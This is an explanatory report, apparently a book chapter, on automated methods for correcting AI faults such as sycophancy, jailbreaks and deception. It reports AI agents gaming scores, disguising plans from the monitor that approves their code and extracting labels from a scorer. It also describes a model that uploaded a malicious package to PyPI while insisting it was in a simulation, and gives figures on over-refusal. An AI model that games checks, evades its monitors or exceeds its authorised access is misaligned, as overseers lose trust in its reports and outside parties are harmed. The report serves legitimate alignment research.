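Formulas calculate the new weights, but people make most of the decisions behind the edits. For ROME, a person supplies the new fact and usually accepts the default layer. AlphaEdit also needs someone to decide which facts to protect. Steer2Edit automates more, since a formula selects the heads and neurons to change in every layer. But for some models, Sun and colleagues switched off all the edits to attention or all the edits to MLPs after seeing that those edits made little difference.

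They also had to set the strength by choosing one value of ρ for attention, another for MLPs, and a value of α. They began with five values for each of the three, or 125 combinations, and discarded any that produced nonsense on 20 simple prompts. They then chose a narrower range for each model and behaviour. The search takes minutes. But they ranked the settings by the target behaviour alone, which favours strong edits and may explain part of the lost accuracy. A developer could instead limit the loss of accuracy and look for the strongest edit within that limit.

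The choice of examples matters at least as much, because it defines the behaviour. For safety, Sun and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary ones, so the vector may represent dangerous subjects as well as refusal. For reasoning, they compared the shortest 5% of a model's solutions to school mathematics problems with the longest 5%. The short solutions probably come from easier problems, so the vector may partly represent how easy a problem is. Comparing short and long solutions to the same problem would avoid this.

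## An agent that builds its own corrective training data

In Steer2Edit, people chose the examples that defined each behaviour. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) leave most of that choice to AI agents. A3 (Automated Alignment Agent) starts from one example of a model misbehaving, writes training data to correct the fault, fine-tunes the model, and uses the results to decide what to try next. People chose A3's training methods, mainly supervised fine-tuning, whereas the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also propose the training methods.

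The main target was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the chat model from the triage study. The process has seven steps:

1. A person or an auditing tool supplies a user's query and the model's bad answer.
2. A language model describes what went wrong and forms a first hypothesis about the kind of query that triggers it.
3. The data generation agent proposes further hypotheses. Each one differs from an earlier hypothesis by at most two changes of topic or structure.
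4. For each hypothesis, a test-writing tool called Bloom produces 20 harmful queries. Replacing their harmful elements gives 20 benign counterparts.
5. Before it proposes more hypotheses, the agent reads all the earlier ones, with sample queries and the target model's error rates on them.
6. Another agent divides the data into training, validation and final test sets.
7. A fine-tuning agent trains the model, studies the result, changes the settings and trains again.

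If the first example is a user who talks the model out of a correct date, the next hypotheses might be that the model also gives in when the dispute is about medicine or when the user claims to be a teacher. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each produced 1,000 to 1,200 harmful queries per fault and as many benign ones.

"Harmful" has a broad meaning here, as the three faults show:

| Fault | Harmful query | Benign counterpart | Overcorrection |
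|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user rejects a correct answer | The user points out a real mistake | The model defends its mistake |
| Political bias | A question on a political topic | A factual or apolitical question | The model hedges a plain answer |
| Nested jailbreaks | Several jailbreak techniques combined in a harmful request | A similar pattern around a safe request | The model refuses |

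About 70% of the data goes to training, 20% to validation and 10% to the final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that are absent from training and that the splitting agent judges to be clearly different. If the agent had split individual queries at random, the test would have contained close variants of the training queries. However, the test hypotheses all derive from the same first example as the training hypotheses, and the same tool generated their queries.

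### Two error rates and a mix

Zhang and colleagues measure the correction with two rates:

safety failure rate = harmful queries that produce the fault / all harmful queries

false positive rate = benign queries that produce an overcorrection / all benign queries

A model that never changed its answer would have a sycophancy failure rate of 0% but a false positive rate of 100%. The goal was therefore to minimise false positives while keeping the failure rate below 5% and losing no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

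To reach it, the fine-tuning agent sets the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the number of new weights that LoRA adds. It also decides how much each hypothesis counts and how much general data to mix in. The general data pairs queries from Dolci, the collection that Bhalla and colleagues inspected, with answers the target model generated before the correction. Training on these answers helps the model keep its ordinary behaviour, much as the KL penalty did in the goblin experiments.

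### Why the harmless queries matter

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) compared safety fine-tuning with and without benign queries. They had Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times and ranked the prompts by how often the answers were harmful. They then trained the model on its own safe answers to the hardest half of the prompts that sometimes succeeded. In the versions with benign queries, they alternated these examples with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

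| Training of Llama 3 8B | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

To judge these rates, a developer needs to know how common jailbreaks are. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, then in a million requests the unmixed training would prevent 94 successful attacks and cause the model to refuse about 275,000 additional ordinary requests. With the mixed training, the figures would be 64 and about 98,000. Few developers would accept either result for a general assistant, though they might for a model that could help with a very dangerous task.

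The benign queries also need to resemble the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the request may learn to refuse those parts too. The researchers made harmful training queries harmless with as few changes as possible. A Llama 3 model trained only on refusals refused all of these queries and 96% of much looser paraphrases.

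Zhang and colleagues then used 248 benign examples based on such rewrites in place of about 22,000 general instructions. On a Qwen 2.5 model whose safety training had been removed, refusals of school mathematics questions fell from 30.4% with the general instructions to zero. On a harder set of harmless queries, refusals fell from 99.6% to 51.6%, still far above the 10.4% before any safety training. Successful attacks rose from 0.5% to 4.9% on one test. The result supports the design of A3, which builds its benign counterparts in a similar way, although they do not compare matched counterparts with general ones.

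Evidence from other work also supports looking for queries that the model currently gets wrong. *DataRx* (2026) ranks safety examples by how much more strongly the recommended answer refuses than the model's own answer does. With examples from one public dataset, attacks on Qwen 2.5 succeeded 50.1% of the time when the examples were selected at random and 12.3% when they were selected by rank. But one of the lowest-ranked examples recommended a way to slip an insect into someone's food, so part of the gain may come from avoiding bad data. In the mixed training by Gupta, Shah and Zhang, the hardest jailbreaks gave better protection than random ones but also caused many more refusals of harmless lookalikes.

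A developer can also change the answers rather than the mix. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each refusal into the statement that the model won't help and the explanation of why. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. Anthropic's work on blackmail, which used data designed to teach reasons, also suggests that developers should pay as much attention to the content of the answers as to the choice of queries.

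### Results on Qwen

After fine-tuning against sycophancy, Qwen failed on 5.3% of the harmful queries from unfamiliar hypotheses and overcorrected on 1.1% of the benign ones. The failure rate is slightly above the 5% goal, but the test is too small to show whether the true rate is also above it. Five failures in about 100 harmful queries are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 12%.

Zhang and colleagues also report large reductions in failures for political bias and nested jailbreaks, and say that A3's models beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on these targeted tests. That comparison favours A3 because only its models were trained on data from the same generator as the tests and towards the same definition of a good answer.

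Tests from outside the project are better evidence. They cover two of the three faults, and Zhang and colleagues report none for nested jailbreaks.

| Test | Original Qwen | Corrected for sycophancy | Corrected for political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | not given |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | not given | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
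| GPQA, graduate-level science | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

Both corrections clearly carried over to queries that A3 had not written. General ability seems to have changed little, but these tests are too imprecise to confirm a loss of 1% or less. Their margins of error suggest about 400 questions per test, so one percentage point is only about four questions.

The sycophancy test comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. It has four parts, which measure whether a model:

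- praises a text more when the user likes it;
- abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- shifts its answer towards an opinion the user has stated;
- repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

A3's training conversations closely resemble the second part, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which parts they ran. If the score covers all four parts, the correction generalised to quite different forms of flattery. If it covers only the second, the model improved on a task much like its training but still failed 42% of the time.

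The wording of the user's challenge may explain some of the gap between 5.3% and 42%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited a different sycophancy test and found that models follow the user far more often when the objection names an alternative answer. The increase ranged from 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, and was 45.7 points on multiple-choice questions for Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller relative of A3's target. The paper also recommends reporting separately how often a model gives in when the user is wrong and when the user is right. A3's internal tests do this, but the fall from 68% to 42% is a single figure, so it could partly reflect a model that has become more stubborn.

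In the political test, the model writes the same kind of text for two opposing sides, for example an argument for Republican and for Democratic healthcare policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports three scores: how evenly the model treats both requests, how often it mentions opposing views, and how often it refuses. How to interpret the corrected Qwen's 70.4% depends on which score it is. For even treatment, it would be slightly above Llama 4 (66%) and well below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). For opposing views, it would be far above the highest score Anthropic reported, 46% for Claude Opus 4.1. A very high score for opposing views might not be an improvement, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a balanced one.

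### Examples in the prompt

A3 can also place 20 of its examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The agent decides how many to take from each hypothesis, tests the selection and revises it. Its selections often worked better than random ones. But on unfamiliar sycophancy queries, the model failed 35% of the time with the examples in its prompt, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning, and its false positive rate was 2.3% compared with 1.1%. Prompts written by GEPA, the automatic search described earlier, reduced failures more than the 20 examples did in this experiment but did worse in other settings.

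Fine-tuning had two advantages in this comparison. It could use hundreds of training queries, and the agent had 30 attempts to find good settings, compared with five trials for the prompts. Zhang and colleagues also do not report results for a short written instruction, such as asking the model not to abandon a correct answer just because the user objects. That would be the obvious correction to choose by hand, and testing it takes only minutes.

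### Comparisons with manual work

In the closest comparison with a person's work, the researchers tuned the training settings by hand and kept them fixed. They trained on 15% general data and 85% data from A3, drawing the queries at random from the hypotheses and setting the harmful share of A3's data at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Because this baseline also uses the data that A3 generated, it tests only whether the agent is better at choosing the mix and the settings.

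The agent also had 30 attempts, compared with five. Suppose every run's model had a true failure rate of 7%, measured on 220 harmful validation queries with independent errors. The best of 30 runs would score about 3.5% and the best of five about 5%, even though all the models were equally good. This affects the final test less, because Zhang and colleagues selected runs by their validation scores.

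Another baseline was automated but did not adapt. Bloom generated ten times as many prompts as necessary, and software kept the tenth that produced the worst answers. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on rewritten versions of those answers. On nested jailbreaks, this model failed on 19% of the validation queries and 12.7% of the final test queries, with false positives of 8.3% and 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues credit A3's advantage to its adaptive hypotheses and its reweighting of the data, but the baseline lacked both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The baseline also did better on the final test than on validation, although the final test was meant to be harder. It had not trained on A3's hypotheses, so the two sets should have been equally unfamiliar to it. This raises a doubt about the final test, though with so few queries the difference may be chance.

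For sycophancy, the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen on a human-designed dataset from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023). This made Qwen more sycophantic on A3's tests and worse on the outside test. The dataset was a poor match for the fault. It uses labelled sentences from 17 public datasets, turned into claims such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented professor agrees or disagrees with a claim and asks for the model's view. The model answers once, whereas A3's tests are mostly conversations in which the user disputes the model's answer.

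Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give a reason to expect this difference to matter. They measured 13 versions of open models at successive training stages and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained version. Data that corrects one behaviour may therefore do little for the other.

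Wei and colleagues had also warned about small models. Their data reduced sycophancy in all four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on questions of opinion, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum in another test. Wei and colleagues removed claims that a model could not judge correctly without the professor's opinion, since it might otherwise learn to answer at random. Zhang and colleagues do not mention repeating this filter for Qwen, and they used the settings and mix from their other experiments. The result shows that an old dataset for a related fault can do harm, but not how well someone would do by writing new data for this fault and tuning the training to it.

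### The weak result on Llama

When the researchers used their hand-tuned Qwen settings on Llama 3.1 8B, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, close to chance on a test with ten options per question. They take this as evidence that developers need an agent to choose the settings. But the fall shows only that settings tuned for one model can badly hurt another's performance. Nobody retuned them by hand for Llama, which a person who saw a score of 12% would presumably have done.

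A3 avoided the collapse by using general data for 85% of the training, but this weakened the correction. The failure rate on sycophancy fell by just over 2% and the false positive rate by 6%. If these are percentage points, the drop in failures amounts to two or three answers on a test of 100 harmful queries, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result mainly to the fact that only 15% of the training targeted the fault. They advise developers to include corrective data in the original post-training instead of adding it to a finished model. That may protect the model's abilities, but A3 would lose much of its speed because developers would have to repeat the post-training for each new fault.

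### What people still supplied

People chose the three faults, the desired behaviour, the judge's instructions, the thresholds for success, the general dataset and the ability tests. The result for political bias depends largely on how bias is defined, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. Having an agent optimise for balanced answers cannot show a developer when balance is the wrong goal.

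The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had a simpler task than most AI judges. Its instructions stated whether each query was harmful and what a good answer would do, so it only had to compare the model's answer with that description. This should reduce errors of judgement, but the judge depends on the labels being right. If A3 wrote a conversation in which the user was right and labelled the user as wrong, Qwen would learn to reject a valid correction, and the judge would count that as a success. Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of the labels. A small check, reading one harmful and one benign query from each of 60 hypotheses, would take two hours at a minute per query.

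## Automated researchers compared with human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents choose the training method, a choice A3 had left to people. They also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for the same tests. Each agent, which they call an automated alignment researcher (AAR), ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The AARs worked on ten failures, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

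### The research loop

1. Four "librarian" agents search the web for earlier work on the failure and write a shared survey, with a recipe for each method they find.
2. Five AARs start work in parallel. Each one reads the survey, a briefing on the failure and a leaderboard of results so far, then picks an idea.
3. The AAR writes a training program and a short paper that describes the method before there are any results.
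4. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that copies answers from the AAR itself or from a larger model. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
5. The program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The AAR sees the scores but never the test questions.
7. The result goes onto the leaderboard and a forum that all five AARs can read. The AAR then starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on its earlier attempts.

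The loop runs for 48 hours or until the scores stop improving. Nine of the ten failures received between 151 and 221 attempts, and the tenth, reward hacking, received 44.

Without the ban on copying, an AAR could write good answers itself and train the small model to imitate them. That would show only that Opus 4.8 behaves better than a small model. Under the ban, 74% of the methods drew on the target model's own answers.

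The score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The AARs try to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Suppose a model starts at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60 on three benchmarks and training raises it to 0.95, 0.76 and 0.64. The closed fractions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 53%, but their geometric mean is

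(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.38

or 38%. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.60, the whole score would have been zero, however good the other two were.

### Results on the ten failures

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma 2 2B | 82% |
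| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo 3 7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% |
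| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo 3 7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a belief the user has stated | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the failures by difficulty, because each failure has its own benchmarks and target model. The researchers chose a model with a lot of room to improve for each failure.

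Sycophancy had the weakest result, and extra runs on it suggest how much the freedom to choose a training method helped. When the AARs could build any data they liked but had to use supervised fine-tuning, as A3 mostly did, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. A second group, which could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7%. With no restriction, the AARs closed 26.4%. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and trained the model to imitate that copy. There was only one run of each kind, so the smaller differences could be chance.

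All ten winners also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Some of these benchmarks were more demanding than others. The one for power seeking used other games from a collection that the AARs had already optimised against, while the one for prompt injection used a new setting, in which the model acts as an agent with tools.

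Even the held-out prompt-injection benchmark can fail to reveal that a correction is narrow. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise for. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but of the other two benchmarks in the usual set, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% on the other. It closed 69.4% on the held-out benchmark, so a developer who looked only at that result would have thought the method general. Jailbreak teams that optimised for a single benchmark also improved on it, but their best methods showed almost no average change on three others. Optimising for several benchmarks at once therefore seems important to the design.

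The next test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the model talking to the target and the judge. The researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score for this test, so Petri, unlike the held-out benchmark, played no part in selecting the method. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

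The researchers also ran the selected training programs on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. The largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters.

Much of the search may have done little to improve the audit results. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in a three-turn audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-leaderboard method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. These figures cover only two failures and a few methods for each, which is too few to tell whether the benefit of further searching levels off.

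### Thirty ideas from 28 people

The human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They followed the same rules as the AARs and had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, the training data and how to generate that data. A second expert reviewed every submission. The study team then implemented the ideas and trained the target model on each one three times. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

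The AARs beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). Five AARs worked in parallel, so the average is equivalent to 32 agent-hours. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, while the AARs closed 67%. On sycophancy, the best of four human ideas closed 12%, while the AARs closed 26%.

On three of the failures, the human researchers' results were easy to beat. All their ideas on social bias and reward hacking scored zero, so the AARs won with their first acceptable method that scored above zero. On power seeking, the best human idea failed the check on general abilities, and the comparison uses only its safety score. On the other four failures, the AARs took 8.6 hours on average to outperform the human researchers.

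Anthropic's summary of the study gives a more striking comparison for deception: automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. But the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages six ideas, good and bad. According to the same summary, Claude's best method scored 20% higher than the best human proposal. With the automated researchers at 82%, that implies about 68% for the best human proposal.

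The human researchers also received no feedback on the one description each submitted, whereas an AAR saw its score on each benchmark after every attempt and could fix whatever had failed. Scoring by geometric mean makes this disadvantage worse, because an otherwise good idea scores zero if one benchmark doesn't improve.

The two best ideas on deception show that such repairs may matter a lot. Gemma might correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, then go along with a document that says it is Sydney. Both ideas train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples. The person's version concentrates on prompts where Gemma gave in, while the AAR's adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The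 person described the training settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to do so.

The AARs' early ideas were not obviously better than the human ones. On jailbreaks, five agents worked for 14.5 hours before any of their methods passed 10%. A fairer test would compare each AAR's first idea with the human ideas, or let people revise their ideas after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues accept that their comparison is not direct, and see it as support for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, AARs find promising methods and people refine them.

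### Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores

The AARs' result is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and every score contains some error. Suppose that all 150 methods are equally good and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that every error is smaller than z standard deviations is Φ(z)^150, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The typical maximum is the value at which this chance is one half:

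Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954, so z ≈ 2.6

The winner's score would therefore lie about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value, even though the winner was no better than the rest.

In percentage points, this depends on the size of the tests, which average about 200 questions each. If the untrained model scores 40% on each of three benchmarks and every method truly raises this to 70%, closing half the gap to a perfect score, the random error on each benchmark is about 3.2 percentage points. This is 5.4% of the gap, or about 3.1% when the three benchmarks are combined. The best of 150 such methods would appear to close about 58% of the gap instead of 50%.

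Selection also inflates the human researchers' best score, but by less. The best of six equally good ideas would typically score about 1.2 standard deviations too high, and training each idea three times should reduce this error. The bias is smaller for real methods because they differ in quality. Selection bias cannot explain a 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could account for a good part of the 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy.

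Scoring the winners again on new questions would remove most of this bias. The comparison with untrained models does this with held-out benchmarks and Petri, but the published comparison with people uses the benchmarks that the AARs had spent up to two days optimising for.

A lead on those benchmarks can also disappear in an audit. In another run on sycophancy, the AARs could train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The best of these closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary run at the same stage. When audited with Petri, it did worse than the best method from the ordinary run and barely better than the untrained model.

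### Human ideas as a starting point

To test whether human guidance helps the AARs, the researchers started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs without one. The AARs had to implement the idea faithfully first but could abandon it later. Both groups reached similar scores.

Giving each AAR in a team a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, these teams began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, nearly all the methods belonged to one family, whatever the teams had started with.

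This comparison shows that one more human idea adds little once the agents have the literature and many rounds of feedback, not that human ideas are unnecessary. Every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following work by Wei and colleagues. Their original dataset had made Qwen more sycophantic in the A3 experiments. The best sycophancy score was 29.4% in a run with the survey and 20.7% in a run without it. Neither run had internet access.

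An earlier study found that starting points do matter. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Agents given different, deliberately vague research directions improved much faster than agents given none, which soon settled on similar ideas. The April and August results may differ because the April directions were broad, while the human ideas in August were detailed recipes. The tasks also differed, and the August agents had a literature survey.

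The April study also let the human researchers iterate. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% after five days, but they used 800 agent-hours and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so this result also benefits from selection. The agents could also invent new methods instead of only tuning existing ones.

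### What each side cost

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AAR at roughly $4 an hour and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. A full run for one failure and a single human idea therefore cost similar amounts:

5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960

1 person × 8 hours × $150 = $1,200

A developer can get about 150 methods with test results for $960, or one idea that nobody has tried for up to $1,200. Agents took 32 agent-hours on average, or about $128, to outperform the best human idea.

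However, the $4 covers only the use of the AI model. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs add about 75 GPU-hours, and scoring adds more. The April study cost $22 per agent-hour, including computing. At that rate, 240 agent-hours would cost $5,280, though this is only a rough estimate because the April study's experiments were different. That amount would pay for at least four human ideas, but those ideas would also need computing and someone to implement them.

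Neither total includes the work of choosing the benchmarks. For each candidate, people read about 25 questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were right and that the test produced the behaviour it was meant to. The cost advantage therefore applies once good tests exist, and it grows if a developer can reuse them for many models.

### Losses that the ability check allowed

The AARs had to preserve the model's scores on MMLU, on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can verify. The evaluator rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. GSM8K and IFEval had 200 questions each, so a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points on either would usually pass.

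Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods. They fell by 9.5 to 12 points for the methods that won on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered school mathematics scores by 10 points, and the one for social bias lowered them by 5. General knowledge scores stayed level or improved for eight of the ten methods.

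Any one drop could be chance, but ten out of ten probably reflect a real decline. This decline may be predictable, because several of the corrections teach a model to resist something in its prompt, such as a hidden command or a user's pressure, and a small model may learn to resist legitimate instructions as well. The AAR's deception method included examples to prevent this, but the drop for deception was still among the largest.

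A developer could use more test questions, or subtract any loss of ability from the score instead of applying a pass mark. With a pass mark, a method that lowers instruction-following by 10 points but scores slightly better on safety ranks above one that doesn't lower it at all.

### Cheating

After the runs, AI monitors searched the AARs' work and written reasoning for cheating. They found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and some of these involved more than one kind:

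- In 26 cases, the AAR submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8 cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves the code.

Only one of these methods reached the top three for the failure it targeted, because a repeat scored well by chance, and none became a reported winner. But an AAR that submits many slight variations of one method gets much the same benefit as one that resubmits the same model, without breaking a rule. Excluding the 39 cases therefore removes little of the selection bias.

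The 2.4% is also a minimum, because it counts only the cheating that the monitors found. The monitors were Claude models, and the final reviewer was Opus 4.8, the same model as the AARs. Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of them, but it warns that future models' reasoning may not reveal them.

The agents in the April study found more inventive tricks. In one task, they had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak model. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents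 found new ones after each fix. In the August study, the AARs submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which makes it much harder to extract individual labels.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. When agents optimise for human approval, the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues reply that their study uses a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether a method works. This reduces the problem, but people still chose the benchmarks, and AI judges do the scoring on some of them.

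The method also has nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. An AAR could have started work on GPT-4o's sycophancy or the goblin metaphors only after people had noticed the behaviour and built a test for it.

### Correcting ten failures together

Correcting one failure may make another worse, and a score for the first alone would not show this. The researchers therefore ran two larger experiments in which agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. These differ somewhat from the earlier ten and include self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance. The target models were GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve AARs worked on each model for seven days, with eight GPUs per agent, and a Petri audit of 548 conversations scored every attempt.

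With ten behaviours, an ordinary geometric mean would too often be zero, so the researchers adjusted it:

score = (k / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

Here k is the number of behaviours that improved, and each c is the fraction of the gap closed on one of them. A method that closes 30% of the gap on eight of ten behaviours and none of it on the other two scores 0.8 × 30% = 24%.

On GLM, the best accepted method scored 21.6%, and the average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92. On Qwen, the best accepted method scored 38.7%, and the average audit score fell from 6.54 to 4.30. Corrections rarely conflicted much with one another. On Qwen, 141 of 227 attempts improved all ten behaviours, and the check for a significant decline in any of them never rejected an attempt.

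One attempt on GLM scored 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, but the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. A separate check for such refusals caused 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM. The winner only just passed this check, and a lucky measurement may have helped, since the agents had made hundreds of attempts. Without the check, the search would have selected a model that looked much safer largely because it refused more.

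These runs were also far more expensive. Running twelve agents for a week cost about $8,000, at $4 an hour per agent, and the 96 GPUs also used more than 16,000 GPU-hours for each target model.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The last experiment is the closest to what an AI company would want from an AAR. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some supervised training that included alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. As in the joint experiments, it optimised the model's results on a Petri audit of ten failures, with checks for unnecessary refusals and for signs that the model recognised the test.

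The agent tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72%.

The two figures are close, but the agent had optimised for this audit, and 65% is its best result on it. Among 50 equally good datasets, the highest score would typically be about 2.2 standard deviations too high by chance. Anthropic's work on blackmail gives another reason for caution, because training on scenarios like the test lowered the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Petri covers a wider range of situations than those tests did, but a different audit of the finished model would be better evidence.

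Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The evidence does not support an advantage that large, because production training has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures in an audit. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement lasts through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Opus 4.8 would need to undergo if Anthropic used the data early in training.

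Still, the result is better than the April study's attempt to use an agent's discovery in production. That study's best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics data and 47% on new programming data. But when Wen and colleagues adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it produced an improvement of 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they read the model's preferences too crudely, but also note that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. The April agents searched for methods on small models, and people then applied one to a large model, whereas Sonnet 5 searched on the model it was correcting. If that explains the better result, a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model, and every attempt would require training a model of that size.

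## What record a correction leaves and who can check it

The company that makes a correction is best placed to check it, because it can search the training data and return to earlier versions of the model. It may still be unable to explain why a fault appeared or why it later became rarer. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

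Anthropic calls one of the underlying faults biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions.

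### Looking for a cause

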